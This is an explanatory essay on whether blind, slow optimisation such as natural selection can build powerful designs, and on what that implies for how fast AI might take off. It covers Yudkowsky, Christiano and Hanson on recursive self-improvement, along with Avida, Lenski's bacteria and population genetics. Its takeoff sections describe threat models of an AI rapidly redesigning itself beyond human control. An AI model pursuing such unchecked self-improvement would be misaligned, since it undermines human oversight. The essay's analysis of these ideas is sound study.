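# Can slow, blind optimisation produce powerful results, and what does this imply for AI takeoff speed?

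## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. It has no foresight, so a mutation spreads or dies out according to its present effects, regardless of what it might make possible a thousand generations later. Over nearly four billion years, natural selection produced eyes, immune systems, wings and the human brain.

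Human engineers have had a small fraction of that time, and in many fields they have already overtaken evolution. On 22 August 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). By 25 August the sprint time was down to 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Another robot had run a half-marathon in April in 50:26, almost seven minutes under the human record. Engineers are still behind in some areas, though. Robot motors now beat muscle in power density and peak torque, but *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) documents that four-legged robots still run well below the top speeds of mammals.

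Some writers conclude from this contrast that a process that can plan, above all an AI working on its own design, might go much further in much less time than evolution, which produced human intelligence without being able to plan. Others reply that human evolution had peculiarities that AI development lacks, or that being better than evolution at design does not guarantee speed. Much of the disagreement depends on a few words that people use loosely.

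### Optimisation: slow, blind, weak

Optimisation is any process that reliably moves designs towards a higher score on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) as the ability to hit small targets in a large search space. If a car's atoms were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not travel anywhere, because very few of the possible arrangements are working vehicles. An optimisation process makes such arrangements probable. Engineers designing a car are one example. Natural selection is another, with reproductive success as its measure, and it produces animals such as cats, which are at least as improbable as cars. Yudkowsky admits that his description is approximate, since neither people nor evolution pursue a perfectly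 consistent goal.

An optimisation process is slow if it gains little per year or per trial, blind if it produces new variants without regard to whether they will help, and weak if its final results are poor. A slow, blind process need not be weak, though it is easy to assume that it is. A process that gains very little per generation can still produce superb designs if it runs for long enough and reliably keeps the better variants. A computer that tries a million random designs a second is blind, but whether it is also slow depends on the problem.

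Flight is a good test case because both evolution and human engineering have produced many fliers. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compared two animals with ten machines. The best animal travelled about 200 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine. Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *Flights of wonder* (2020) that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting help from the wind. She concluded that evolution "mostly won", but the result depends on the measure. When AI Impacts multiplied distance by the mass moved, the best machine did 50 times better than the best animal. The sample is also small, and butterflies don't have to carry passengers, as some aircraft do. Still, on one sensible measure of efficiency, a slow and blind process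 produced a flier far better than any machine in the comparison, which is enough to show that slow, blind optimisation can be powerful.

### Degrees of blindness

Foresight, the opposite of blindness, is the ability to choose a change for the sake of later changes or predicted results. Some processes have more of it than others.

Natural selection has no foresight. Mutations arise from causes such as copying errors, with no tendency to be the ones the organism needs. Which mutations spread is far from random, since useful ones tend to, but selection can't favour a mutation before it is useful.

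Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is partly sighted. A network contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and some measure of error on its training data. At each step the training program calculates, for every parameter at once, how a small change in that parameter would alter the error. It then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it:

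new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

Gradient descent is not blind to the immediate effect of its changes, because it calculates which direction reduces the network's error, whereas mutation can find that direction only by trial. But the calculation uses only the local slope. It gives no information about a much better set of values beyond a ridge of higher error, and nothing in the method accepts a worse network now to reach a better one later.

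In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky lists abilities that human designers have and natural selection lacks. Designers can make a part in anticipation of another that does not exist yet, change several interdependent parts at once, learn from a single test, identify the component causing a problem, and decide which tweaks are worth trying. He reckons that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He estimates that a complex adaptation takes millions of years, because one gene variant has to spread before a second one that depends on it becomes worth having.

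Engineers belong on the scale too. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that technology also advances by trying large numbers of possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines of work. But people can predict the outcome of simple situations, which lets them skip many of the trials, though engineers still build prototypes because their predictions can fail.

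In AI development, gradient descent sets the parameters, while researchers choose the architecture, the data and the objective with whatever foresight they have. An argument that treats AI development as a single optimiser with a single degree of blindness will therefore get something wrong.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree by orders of magnitude about how short a takeoff must be to count as fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Kokotajlo uses this scheme in a study of economic growth. Many people who now say they expect a "slow" takeoff mean one that Bostrom would call moderate.

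Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test instead in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. World output now grows at just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test is therefore whether the world will go through a period of growth that is already extraordinary by historical standards before growth becomes explosive. Christiano expects it will, because he thinks weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds the most powerful ones.

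The test measures smoothness less well than it appears to, as a calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI can do anything people do, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2. With a little ordinary growth added, that is a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2, taking the total from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years, the total rose only from about 1 to 1.5, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

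Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt takeoff. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, his main scenario had the economy growing at an ordinary 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Part of his reasoning is that institutions limit how much better AI affects the economy. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and regulators and manufacturers account for the rest of the delay, then an AI that designs one in an hour would barely change world output. On this view, economic growth could stay steady while capability climbs steeply. Takeoff is a matter of capability, and Christiano's test detects it only through its effect on the economy. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

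### The inference

Put in steps, the argument from evolution to a fast takeoff runs as follows.

1. Evolution is slow and blind.
2. It still produced powerful designs, including human intelligence.
3. A process with foresight finds such designs more easily.
4. An AI that designs AI raises its own rate of improvement.
5. So takeoff could be fast.

Premise (4) is the only one that does not concern evolution. To explain it, Alexander writes in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) that if a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating the next AI, that AI arrives slightly sooner. Later systems might do 5% or 50% of the work, and a system that can do everything people do could take over all of it, with millions of copies running faster than human thought.

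Someone can accept (1) to (3) and still reject (5). Those premises compare two searchers on the same problem, but they don't specify how much harder each new design is to find than the last. An AI could beat evolution at every step and still find that improvements get harder to find faster than it gets better at finding them. Adding (4) isn't enough to establish (5), because (4) doesn't specify how large the effect is. Suppose a first improvement adds 10 points to an AI's research ability, those 10 points let it find another 5, and those 5 let it find another 2.5. If each gain keeps producing a further gain half its size, the total never exceeds 20.

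Something like this has happened. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for finding new rules. According to *Intelligence Explosion*, an online introduction to the subject, the modified rules worked noticeably better and led to a few more modifications, but then the process stalled. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson gives a human example. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart set up a team to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and showed them in a famous public demonstration in 1968 that also included video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. It had never become radically more productive, even at improving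 its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Neither case settles much about AI in general. Eurisko was very weak compared with a human programmer, and Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, whereas (4) is about a system that improves its own ability to make improvements. The two cases do show that a feedback loop can exist and still die out. Whether (5) follows depends on how strong the loop is, and evolution's record is only indirect evidence about that.

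### Where the argument came from

Moravec set out most of the argument in 1976. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that the existence of several intelligent species should give engineers great confidence that they can build intelligence too, just as birds, bats and insects had proved flight possible. Within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, he noted, people had far surpassed these animals. He also expected better AI systems to speed up the work of improving those same systems, an idea close to the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. In his other essay of that year, Moravec added that if nature has evolved a thing, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. Existing brains are good evidence that intelligence can be built but poor evidence about when, and Moravec was badly wrong in thinking that human-equivalent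 machines might arrive by the next decade.

Yudkowsky wrote about this subject in a series of blog essays in November 2007. He wanted to stop people from praising evolution as a brilliant designer, and held that the wonder is that evolution works at all. He argued that the first optimiser was bound to be clumsy, since no earlier optimiser could have designed it. By June 2008 he had sketched the whole inference, and warned that all of it was "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

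Late that year Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on the blog they shared, mainly about whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people's inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky thought an AI's self-improvement might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast his argument as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to redesign itself. Christiano's 2018 essay revived the gradualist case without one of Hanson's less popular assumptions, that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains.

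## How selection without foresight can build complex designs

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variations leave more copies than others. The human immune system does this on a small scale within days. During an infection, the white blood cells that make antibodies multiply, and an enzyme raises the mutation rate in their antibody genes about a millionfold. Most of these mutations do nothing useful, but cells whose antibodies happen to bind the invader more tightly divide more, and their descendants mutate in turn. No step requires information about what a good antibody looks like. Artem Kaznatcheev (2013) notes in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that the process typically stops after six to eight changes to the DNA.

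The later mutations in this example happen to cells that have survived earlier rounds of selection. This is called cumulative selection, because each round starts from the survivors of the last. It is very different from picking the best of one large random batch. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a short computer program now called the weasel program.

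The target of Dawkins's program was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40. A computer generating a million random strings a second would need about 4 × 10^26 years to produce that many. The program started from one random string, made many copies of it with occasional random errors, kept the copy that best matched the target, and bred the next generation from that copy. In the three runs Dawkins reported, it reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

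Selection needs far fewer tries because it keeps partial successes. Getting all 28 characters right at once means searching through 27²⁸ possible strings, but if each correct character can stay in place while the others vary, there are only 27 possibilities to try in each of 28 positions, or 756 in total. In Dawkins's program, a copy can lose a correct letter to a random error, but with enough copies in each generation, some keep the correct letters they had and a few gain another.

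Dawkins warned that the example is misleading. His program compares every string with a phrase he stored in advance, which evolution doesn't have. In nature, the score is how many offspring an organism leaves in its current surroundings, which include the other genes in its body, and the score changes when the surroundings do. The program also rewards each correct letter regardless of the others, even though a half-right sentence is gibberish. Half of an organ gives an organism no advantage unless that half already does something useful. Cumulative selection can therefore work in nature only where partial designs are useful, and whether they are is an empirical question.

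### Parts that depend on one another

The hardest cases to explain seem to be designs that stop working if any single part is missing. Selection could still have built such a design piece by piece, because a part can become indispensable long after it first appears, so earlier versions may have worked without it.

Suppose a gene variant A is useful by itself and spreads through the population. A second variant, B, is useful only in bodies that have A. Nearly all bodies now have A, so B spreads too, followed by C, which needs both A and B. A now always occurs with B and C, so a mutation can replace it with A*, a version that works better than A alongside them but does nothing without them. The finished design then shows no trace of the original A, and removing any part breaks it, although every step was an improvement when it happened.

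The order in which genes spread matters, as a calculation in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* shows. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage in the presence of gene A and none otherwise. While only 1% of the population carries A, one in a hundred carriers of B benefits, so B's average advantage is 0.05%, and chance easily outweighs an advantage that small.

### Digital organisms

Biologists can rarely check an account like this against the history of a real organ, because most of the intermediate forms are extinct and left no fossils. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports a complete history from Avida, a software environment in which small programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processing time.

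Each run began with 3,600 identical programs. Each program had 50 instructions, 15 that it needed to copy itself and 35 that did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions at random. A program could earn extra processing time, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. Harder functions earned larger rewards, from a doubling of speed for the simplest to a 32-fold increase for the hardest, EQU. To perform EQU, a program must compare two strings and output a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ, without any errors. Only one of the 26 available instructions performs any logic, and EQU requires using it at least five times, with other instructions moving the right data into place. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

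After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which they rewarded EQU but not the eight simpler functions. None of these evolved EQU, even though they tested more variants on average than the successful group had (21.5 million against 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and without intermediate rewards the search had nothing to guide it through them.

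Which intermediate functions were rewarded mattered much less. The researchers also withdrew the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, in 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every function was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once under every combination.

The parts of the finished programs depended on one another in the way that makes real organs look impossible to build in stages. In one population that the researchers followed in detail, a single mutation produced the first program able to perform EQU, which had 60 instructions. When the researchers blanked out each instruction in turn, they found that losing any one of 35 destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of these were in place before any program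 could perform EQU, many because they served simpler functions.

Of the 111 steps from the ancestor to that first EQU program, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The 110th step broke one of the simpler functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that exact genome. One of their offspring then gained EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the gain had depended on the earlier damage. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way. Natural selection can't favour a harmful mutation for its later benefits, but a damaged lineage sometimes survives long enough for another mutation to build on the damage.

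An obvious objection is that the researchers rigged the result by rewarding the simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That seems right as a defence of the theory, but people designed Avida's reward schedule, so the experiment can't show how often nature supplies a comparable series of rewarded steps.

### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

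The longest-running test with living organisms had no such schedule. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria double six to seven times before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations it freezes samples, which it can later revive. The liquid also contains twelve times as much citrate as glucose, a leftover from a recipe published in 1950. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't bring the citrate into the cell.

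After more than 31,000 generations, the bacteria in one of the twelve flasks evolved the ability to eat citrate. Their growth turned the flask unusually cloudy in January 2003. Earlier cases of cloudiness had all been contamination, so the laboratory threw the population out and restarted it from a frozen sample, but it was cloudy again within three weeks.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) explains how the bacteria came to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. *E. coli* already had a gene for a citrate transporter, but the gene was silent when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The new arrangement barely worked. When the researchers built it into a related bacterium, the cells didn't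 start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and then grew only fitfully. Even so, they had a 1% advantage over their parent strain. Further duplications gave later bacteria more copies of the new arrangement, and as their use of citrate improved, the population grew several-fold.

It was still unclear why the trait took so long to appear, and why it did so in only one population. It may have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or that population may have acquired earlier mutations that made the trait easier to evolve. Blount tested this by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If rarity were the whole explanation, citrate users should have appeared about equally often from every starting point. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides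 the evolution of innovations* explains that they arose much more often from later samples in all three sets of replays. Replays of 270 clones produced 17 new citrate users, all descended from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) challenged this reading in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*. They put *E. coli* into flasks where citrate was the only food, or where other food ran out quickly, and either left the bacteria there or moved them to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the refinements came within 100. Some of the mutants came from the strain that had founded Lenski's populations, and the genetic changes were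 of the same kind as in his experiment. They concluded that the trait's rarity was an artefact of Lenski's conditions.

The two results fit together better than the dispute suggests. A cell that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains little from that ability if the laboratory dilutes its flask every 24 hours, but a great deal if it has a week with nothing else to eat. Generation counts also understate the amount of searching in 2016, since some of those flasks started with around three billion cells. Neither side has fully explained the original delay. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, propose that a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until competition within the population subsided. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, still dispute how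 much the case reveals about the role of history, while noting that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's experiment. Much the same innovation took over 31,000 generations under one feeding regime and at most about a hundred under another, so for blind selection, how much the first crude version helps can matter more than how difficult the mutation is.

### The eye

In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated how long an eye would take to evolve at a deliberately slow pace. They started with a flat patch of tissue made up of a transparent protective layer, a layer of light-sensitive cells and a layer of dark pigment. They then found a sequence of shapes in which every small change lets the tissue detect more spatial detail. The patch sinks into a pit, the pit's opening narrows until it works like a pinhole camera,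 and a lens forms in the opening.

They divided this route into 1,829 steps, each of which changes some length, width or protein density by 1%. Compounded, that is a change by a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. They were pessimistic mainly in assuming a change of only 0.005% per generation. At that rate, a single step takes 199 generations and the whole route takes about 364,000. If a generation lasts a year, as in many small animals, the route is short enough for eyes to have evolved 1,500 times, according to Stanford University.

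*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, though people often describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. No population of simulated animals evolved. The calculation assumes that selection favours sharper vision in every generation, and it starts with light-sensitive cells and pigment already in place. It covers the eye's shape and optics but not the nerves and brain that make an image useful. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* mentions this omission as a possible limitation, although its preliminary tests of the model's assumptions support the original estimate. The figure of 364,000 is therefore a poor guide to how long any real eye took to evolve. The sequence of intermediate stages is the stronger result, because it answers the old complaint that half an eye is no use. For example, even a shallow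 pit reveals roughly where the light is coming from.

### Fitness landscapes

In the Avida, bacteria and eye examples, success depends on whether a chain of useful intermediate steps exists. Biologists describe this using the fitness landscape, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It is a map on which each point is a possible genome, genomes that differ by one mutation are neighbours, and height represents fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. A peak is a point from which any one mutation lowers fitness, and a population that reaches a low peak may stay there even if much higher ones exist.

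The weasel program climbs the easiest kind of landscape, one with a single peak. Each letter counts separately, so the correct letters can arrive in any order. Real mutations interact, so one that helps alongside a second may do harm without it. In a well-known 2006 experiment, biologists studied five mutations that together make a gene much better at protecting *E. coli* from an antibiotic. They built all 32 combinations. The five mutations can arrive in 120 different orders, but resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them, according to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026). Interactions blocked 85% of the direct routes, but selection could still reach the full set of mutations by any of the other 18.

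A fitness landscape can also have detours around its valleys. Suppose mutations A and B are each harmful alone but helpful together. With only those two mutations, selection couldn't cross the valley between having neither and having both. But if a third mutation, C, makes the intermediate stages harmless, a lineage can acquire C first, then A and B, and finally lose C. Kaznatcheev gives an example of this kind with three genes. Real genomes have an enormous number of possible Cs, so a valley in a map of five mutations may not be a valley in the full landscape.

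Larger experiments partly support this. Laboratories can now test hundreds of thousands of variants of one gene, and Srivastava and colleagues report that a few of the landscapes measured this way have many peaks but are still easy to navigate. In one of them, for a bacterial enzyme called DHFR, uphill routes to essentially all the high peaks start from the same very large set of genomes. But Srivastava and colleagues caution that biologists have mapped few landscapes in such detail, that each map covers only a tiny part of the whole, and that a population won't necessarily take an uphill route that exists. In one family of model landscapes, allowing more alternatives at each position in the genome created more routes to the highest peak but made a population less likely to reach it.

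Useful routes are likely to exist partly because working designs tend to resemble each other. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Making the green one from scratch would be extremely improbable, but making it from the red one is fairly easy. Arguments that compare the few working proteins with the astronomical number of possible ones overlook this because they treat evolution as a series of independent random draws. The number of possible designs matters much less than whether evolution can get from one working design to another.

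### No free lunch

A pair of mathematicians might seem to have proved that none of this can work. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems about search. Take a finite set of candidate designs and a finite set of possible scores, and let f be any assignment of scores to candidates. A search algorithm tests m candidates, never the same one twice, and sees a sequence of scores d. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

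Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible assignment f. If all assignments count equally, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. By any measure of success that depends only on those scores, hill-climbing does no better on average than random guessing, or than deliberately heading downhill.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. If the first candidate scores 1, four assignments remain. The second candidate scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so the first test gives no information about which to try next. The same holds for any number of candidates, because for every assignment in which good designs sit near other good designs, there is another in which they don't.

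The theorem is correct, but as Gyges replies, it constrains a search only if the problem is equally likely to be any of these assignments, and nearly all of them are patternless noise. The weasel program illustrates this with assignments that score a string by how many letters it shares with a target phrase. There are about 10^40 of them, one for each possible target. On every one, a method that keeps each correct letter finishes within 756 tests, while random guessing is hopeless. The theorem allows this because these assignments are a small and highly structured subset of those it averages over. It also applies just as much to methods that plan, so if it showed that evolution can't work, it would show that engineering can't either.

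### Where blind selection fails

Selection without foresight does badly when the fitness landscape lacks helpful structure. The most familiar case is a valley with no way around it, where every path to a better design passes through worse ones. Wright thought that populations needed help from migration or random changes in gene frequency to get from one peak to a higher one. Harmful mutations sometimes provide a way across, as they did in Avida, but a lineage that needs several of them in a row will usually die out before it reaches the other side. An engineer who expects a better design there can put up with a worse prototype for as long as the money lasts.

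The wheel may be an example. According to *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, biologists know of only three times that evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel. Two are molecular: the enzyme ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and the flagellum that many bacteria swim with. No animal travels on wheels and axles. A joint that turns part of the way doesn't become a wheel by turning a little further, and in a large animal a fully rotating part would twist off its own nerves and blood vessels. Molecular rotors avoid this problem because they are made of a few proteins and have no nerves or vessels. But the rarity of wheels doesn't prove that a valley is the cause, since wheels are not much use without flat ground and legs may work better in most places where animals live.

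A less familiar possibility is that a population never gets stuck but keeps climbing without ever reaching a peak. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) distinguishes this failure from stopping on a low peak, and notes that it can happen even when there is only one peak. Three genes with two variants each, written 0 and 1, show how a climb can be longer than necessary. Suppose fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genome differs from the next by one mutation, and the only peak is 100. A population at 000 could reach it with one mutation, but it could also go uphill through all seven steps, switching some genes on and off again. With n genes, the long route has 2^n − 1 steps, which is more than 10^36 for 120 genes.

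In this toy landscape a population would probably find a short cut. In 2013, Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about optimisation algorithms to show that on some single-peaked landscapes it typically won't find one. The peak can be reached from any starting point in fewer than n steps, yet a population that takes uphill mutations at random needs a number of steps that grows faster than any power of n. In 2019 he extended the argument to populations that always take the fittest available mutation. On one of his landscapes, with just 120 genes, reaching the peak would take longer than the universe has existed, even if a new mutation swept through the whole population every second.

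These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether natural landscapes resemble them. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that if the genes whose effects can reverse one another form a tree, with no loops, then every sequence of uphill moves reaches a peak quickly. A population that never reaches a peak need not have poor designs, because it can keep improving indefinitely, and the same work connects such landscapes with open-ended evolution.

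Foresight does not remove this kind of difficulty in general. Kaznatcheev also considered a standard family of model landscapes in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on two other genes. If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, no efficient procedure can find even a local peak on all of them. This limit applies to sexual reproduction, to forms of evolution that nobody has thought of yet, and to any designer, however intelligent, who has to work within a feasible number of computational steps.

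## How slow natural selection is

The examples so far took anywhere from under a hundred generations, for one set of citrate-eating bacteria, to more than 31,000 for another. For the simplest case, a single new mutation that helps its carriers, population genetics gives more general answers about how likely the mutation is to spread and how long that would take.

### One helpful mutation

Most helpful mutations disappear. Each starts in one individual, which may die young for unrelated reasons or simply not pass it on. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927. Suppose each copy of the variant leaves 1 + s copies in the next generation on average, where s is its advantage (0.03 for 3%), and the actual number varies randomly around that average. Let p be the chance that the descendants of a single copy never die out. They die out only if every copy in the next generation founds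 a line that dies out, and for the usual model of random variation this gives

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into p + p²/2 + … = (1 + s)p. When s is small, p is small too, so the terms after p²/2 hardly matter and p ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading. This chance doesn't depend on population size because nearly all the risk of losing the mutation comes in the first few generations, when only a few copies exist.

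A variant that survives this stage grows steadily. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by a factor of 1 + s. In a population of N the ratio starts near 1/N, and it is near N when only one non-carrier is left, so it has to grow by a factor of N² in total:

(1 + s)^t = N², so t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* applies this to a few cases. A variant with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 and 875 to spread through one of 500,000, so a population five times as large adds only 107 generations. A variant with a smaller advantage spreads much more slowly, and one with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a million individuals, roughly the human population in hunter-gatherer times.

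At 25 years per generation, 2,763 human generations take about 69,000 years. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks, which double six or seven times a day, would go through that many in about 14 months. Evolution is slow for large animals in large part because they take so long to grow up.

These figures leave out the wait for the mutation to appear. If copying errors change each DNA base once in 100 million copies, a particular base mutates about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. If each new mutation has a 6% chance of spreading, one that spreads appears after about 1,700 generations on average, and then takes another 920 to spread through the population. In a population of a billion, the same mutation occurs ten times a generation, and one that spreads appears within about two generations. An improvement takes only a little longer to spread through a large population,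 and it appears far sooner.

Yudkowsky compares the spread of a gene to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars, and repeat this until he reached a million. A real manufacturer can borrow money, and competitors can copy a successful product. A gene spreads only through the offspring of its carriers, and it normally stays within its own species, so a gene for better snake venom would not spread to lions.

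### Mutations that have to wait for each other

Delays add up when one mutation is useful only in the presence of another. In the earlier example, gene B helps only alongside gene A. While A is rare, B's average advantage is 0.05%, so a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of spreading, and B would have to arise about a thousand times to succeed. Once everyone has A, B's advantage is the full 5%, the chance is 10%, and B would have to arise only about ten times.

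Yudkowsky estimates that each step takes about a thousand generations. An adaptation that needed a hundred such steps, strictly one after another, would take 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years for a species with human generation times. He bases his contrast between evolution and a human programmer on this reasoning.

B can start spreading before A is universal, so a strict queue is too pessimistic. When half the population has A, the average advantage of B is 2.5% and its chance of spreading is 5%, half of the maximum. A variant reaches this halfway point in half of its total spreading time, so successive steps can overlap considerably. They still can't all happen at once, and a designer's largest advantage over natural selection is being able to change several parts together.

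### Many genes at once

The figure of 768 generations is the time one new mutation takes to spread, not the speed at which a species adapts. In a real population, many variants rise and fall at the same time, and most of them are not new. In a population of a million, a variant with a 1% advantage that 10% of individuals already carry reaches 90% in about 440 generations, with almost no risk of dying out. Spreading from a single copy to the whole population takes the 2,763 generations given above.

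This is why Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, tied the speed of adaptation to existing variation. He stated in 1930 that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. If inherited differences give individuals' relative fitness a standard deviation of 10%, the variance is 0.01, and average fitness rises by about 1% per generation. Three generations would then raise average fitness as much as the single mutation in Yudkowsky's example does in 768. But *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* points out that the usual reading of Fisher's statement holds only under very restrictive conditions. For example, the fitness of each type must not change when the population changes. Selection also uses up the variation it works on, and new harmful mutations keep undoing some of the gain.

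Whether variants can spread side by side depends heavily on recombination, the mixing of genomes through sex or other means. Recombination can bring two helpful mutations from different individuals together in one genome. Without it, the mutations compete, and the descendants of one individual eventually displace those of the other, along with the useful mutation they carried. Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, modelled bacteria that pick up genes from their surroundings and found that even this limited exchange can greatly speed up adaptation in populations of intermediate size.

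*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) describes a simulation in which weak selection at many sites in the genome had a large combined effect. Each individual had 1,000 sites. Each site had a better and a worse version, and the better one raised fitness by 1%. The population had only 40 members, so chance mostly decided what happened at any single site. Even so, genomes under selection ended up with about 670 better versions on average, whereas random genomes have about 500 and almost never reach 550.

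### How many bits per generation

When many genes change together, a measure of evolution's speed has to cover all of them. Several researchers have used the number of bits of information that selection can add to a species' genes in each generation. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so specifying one of the four DNA letters takes two bits.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura gave an early answer. Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely it is to arise by chance. A variant that one individual in a thousand carries has a one in a thousand chance of taking over without any help from selection. If selection makes it take over, that counts as about ten bits, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand. But a variant can replace another only if individuals without it leave fewer descendants.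 Kimura called this loss of fitness the substitutional load, L, and showed that

information gained per generation = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L

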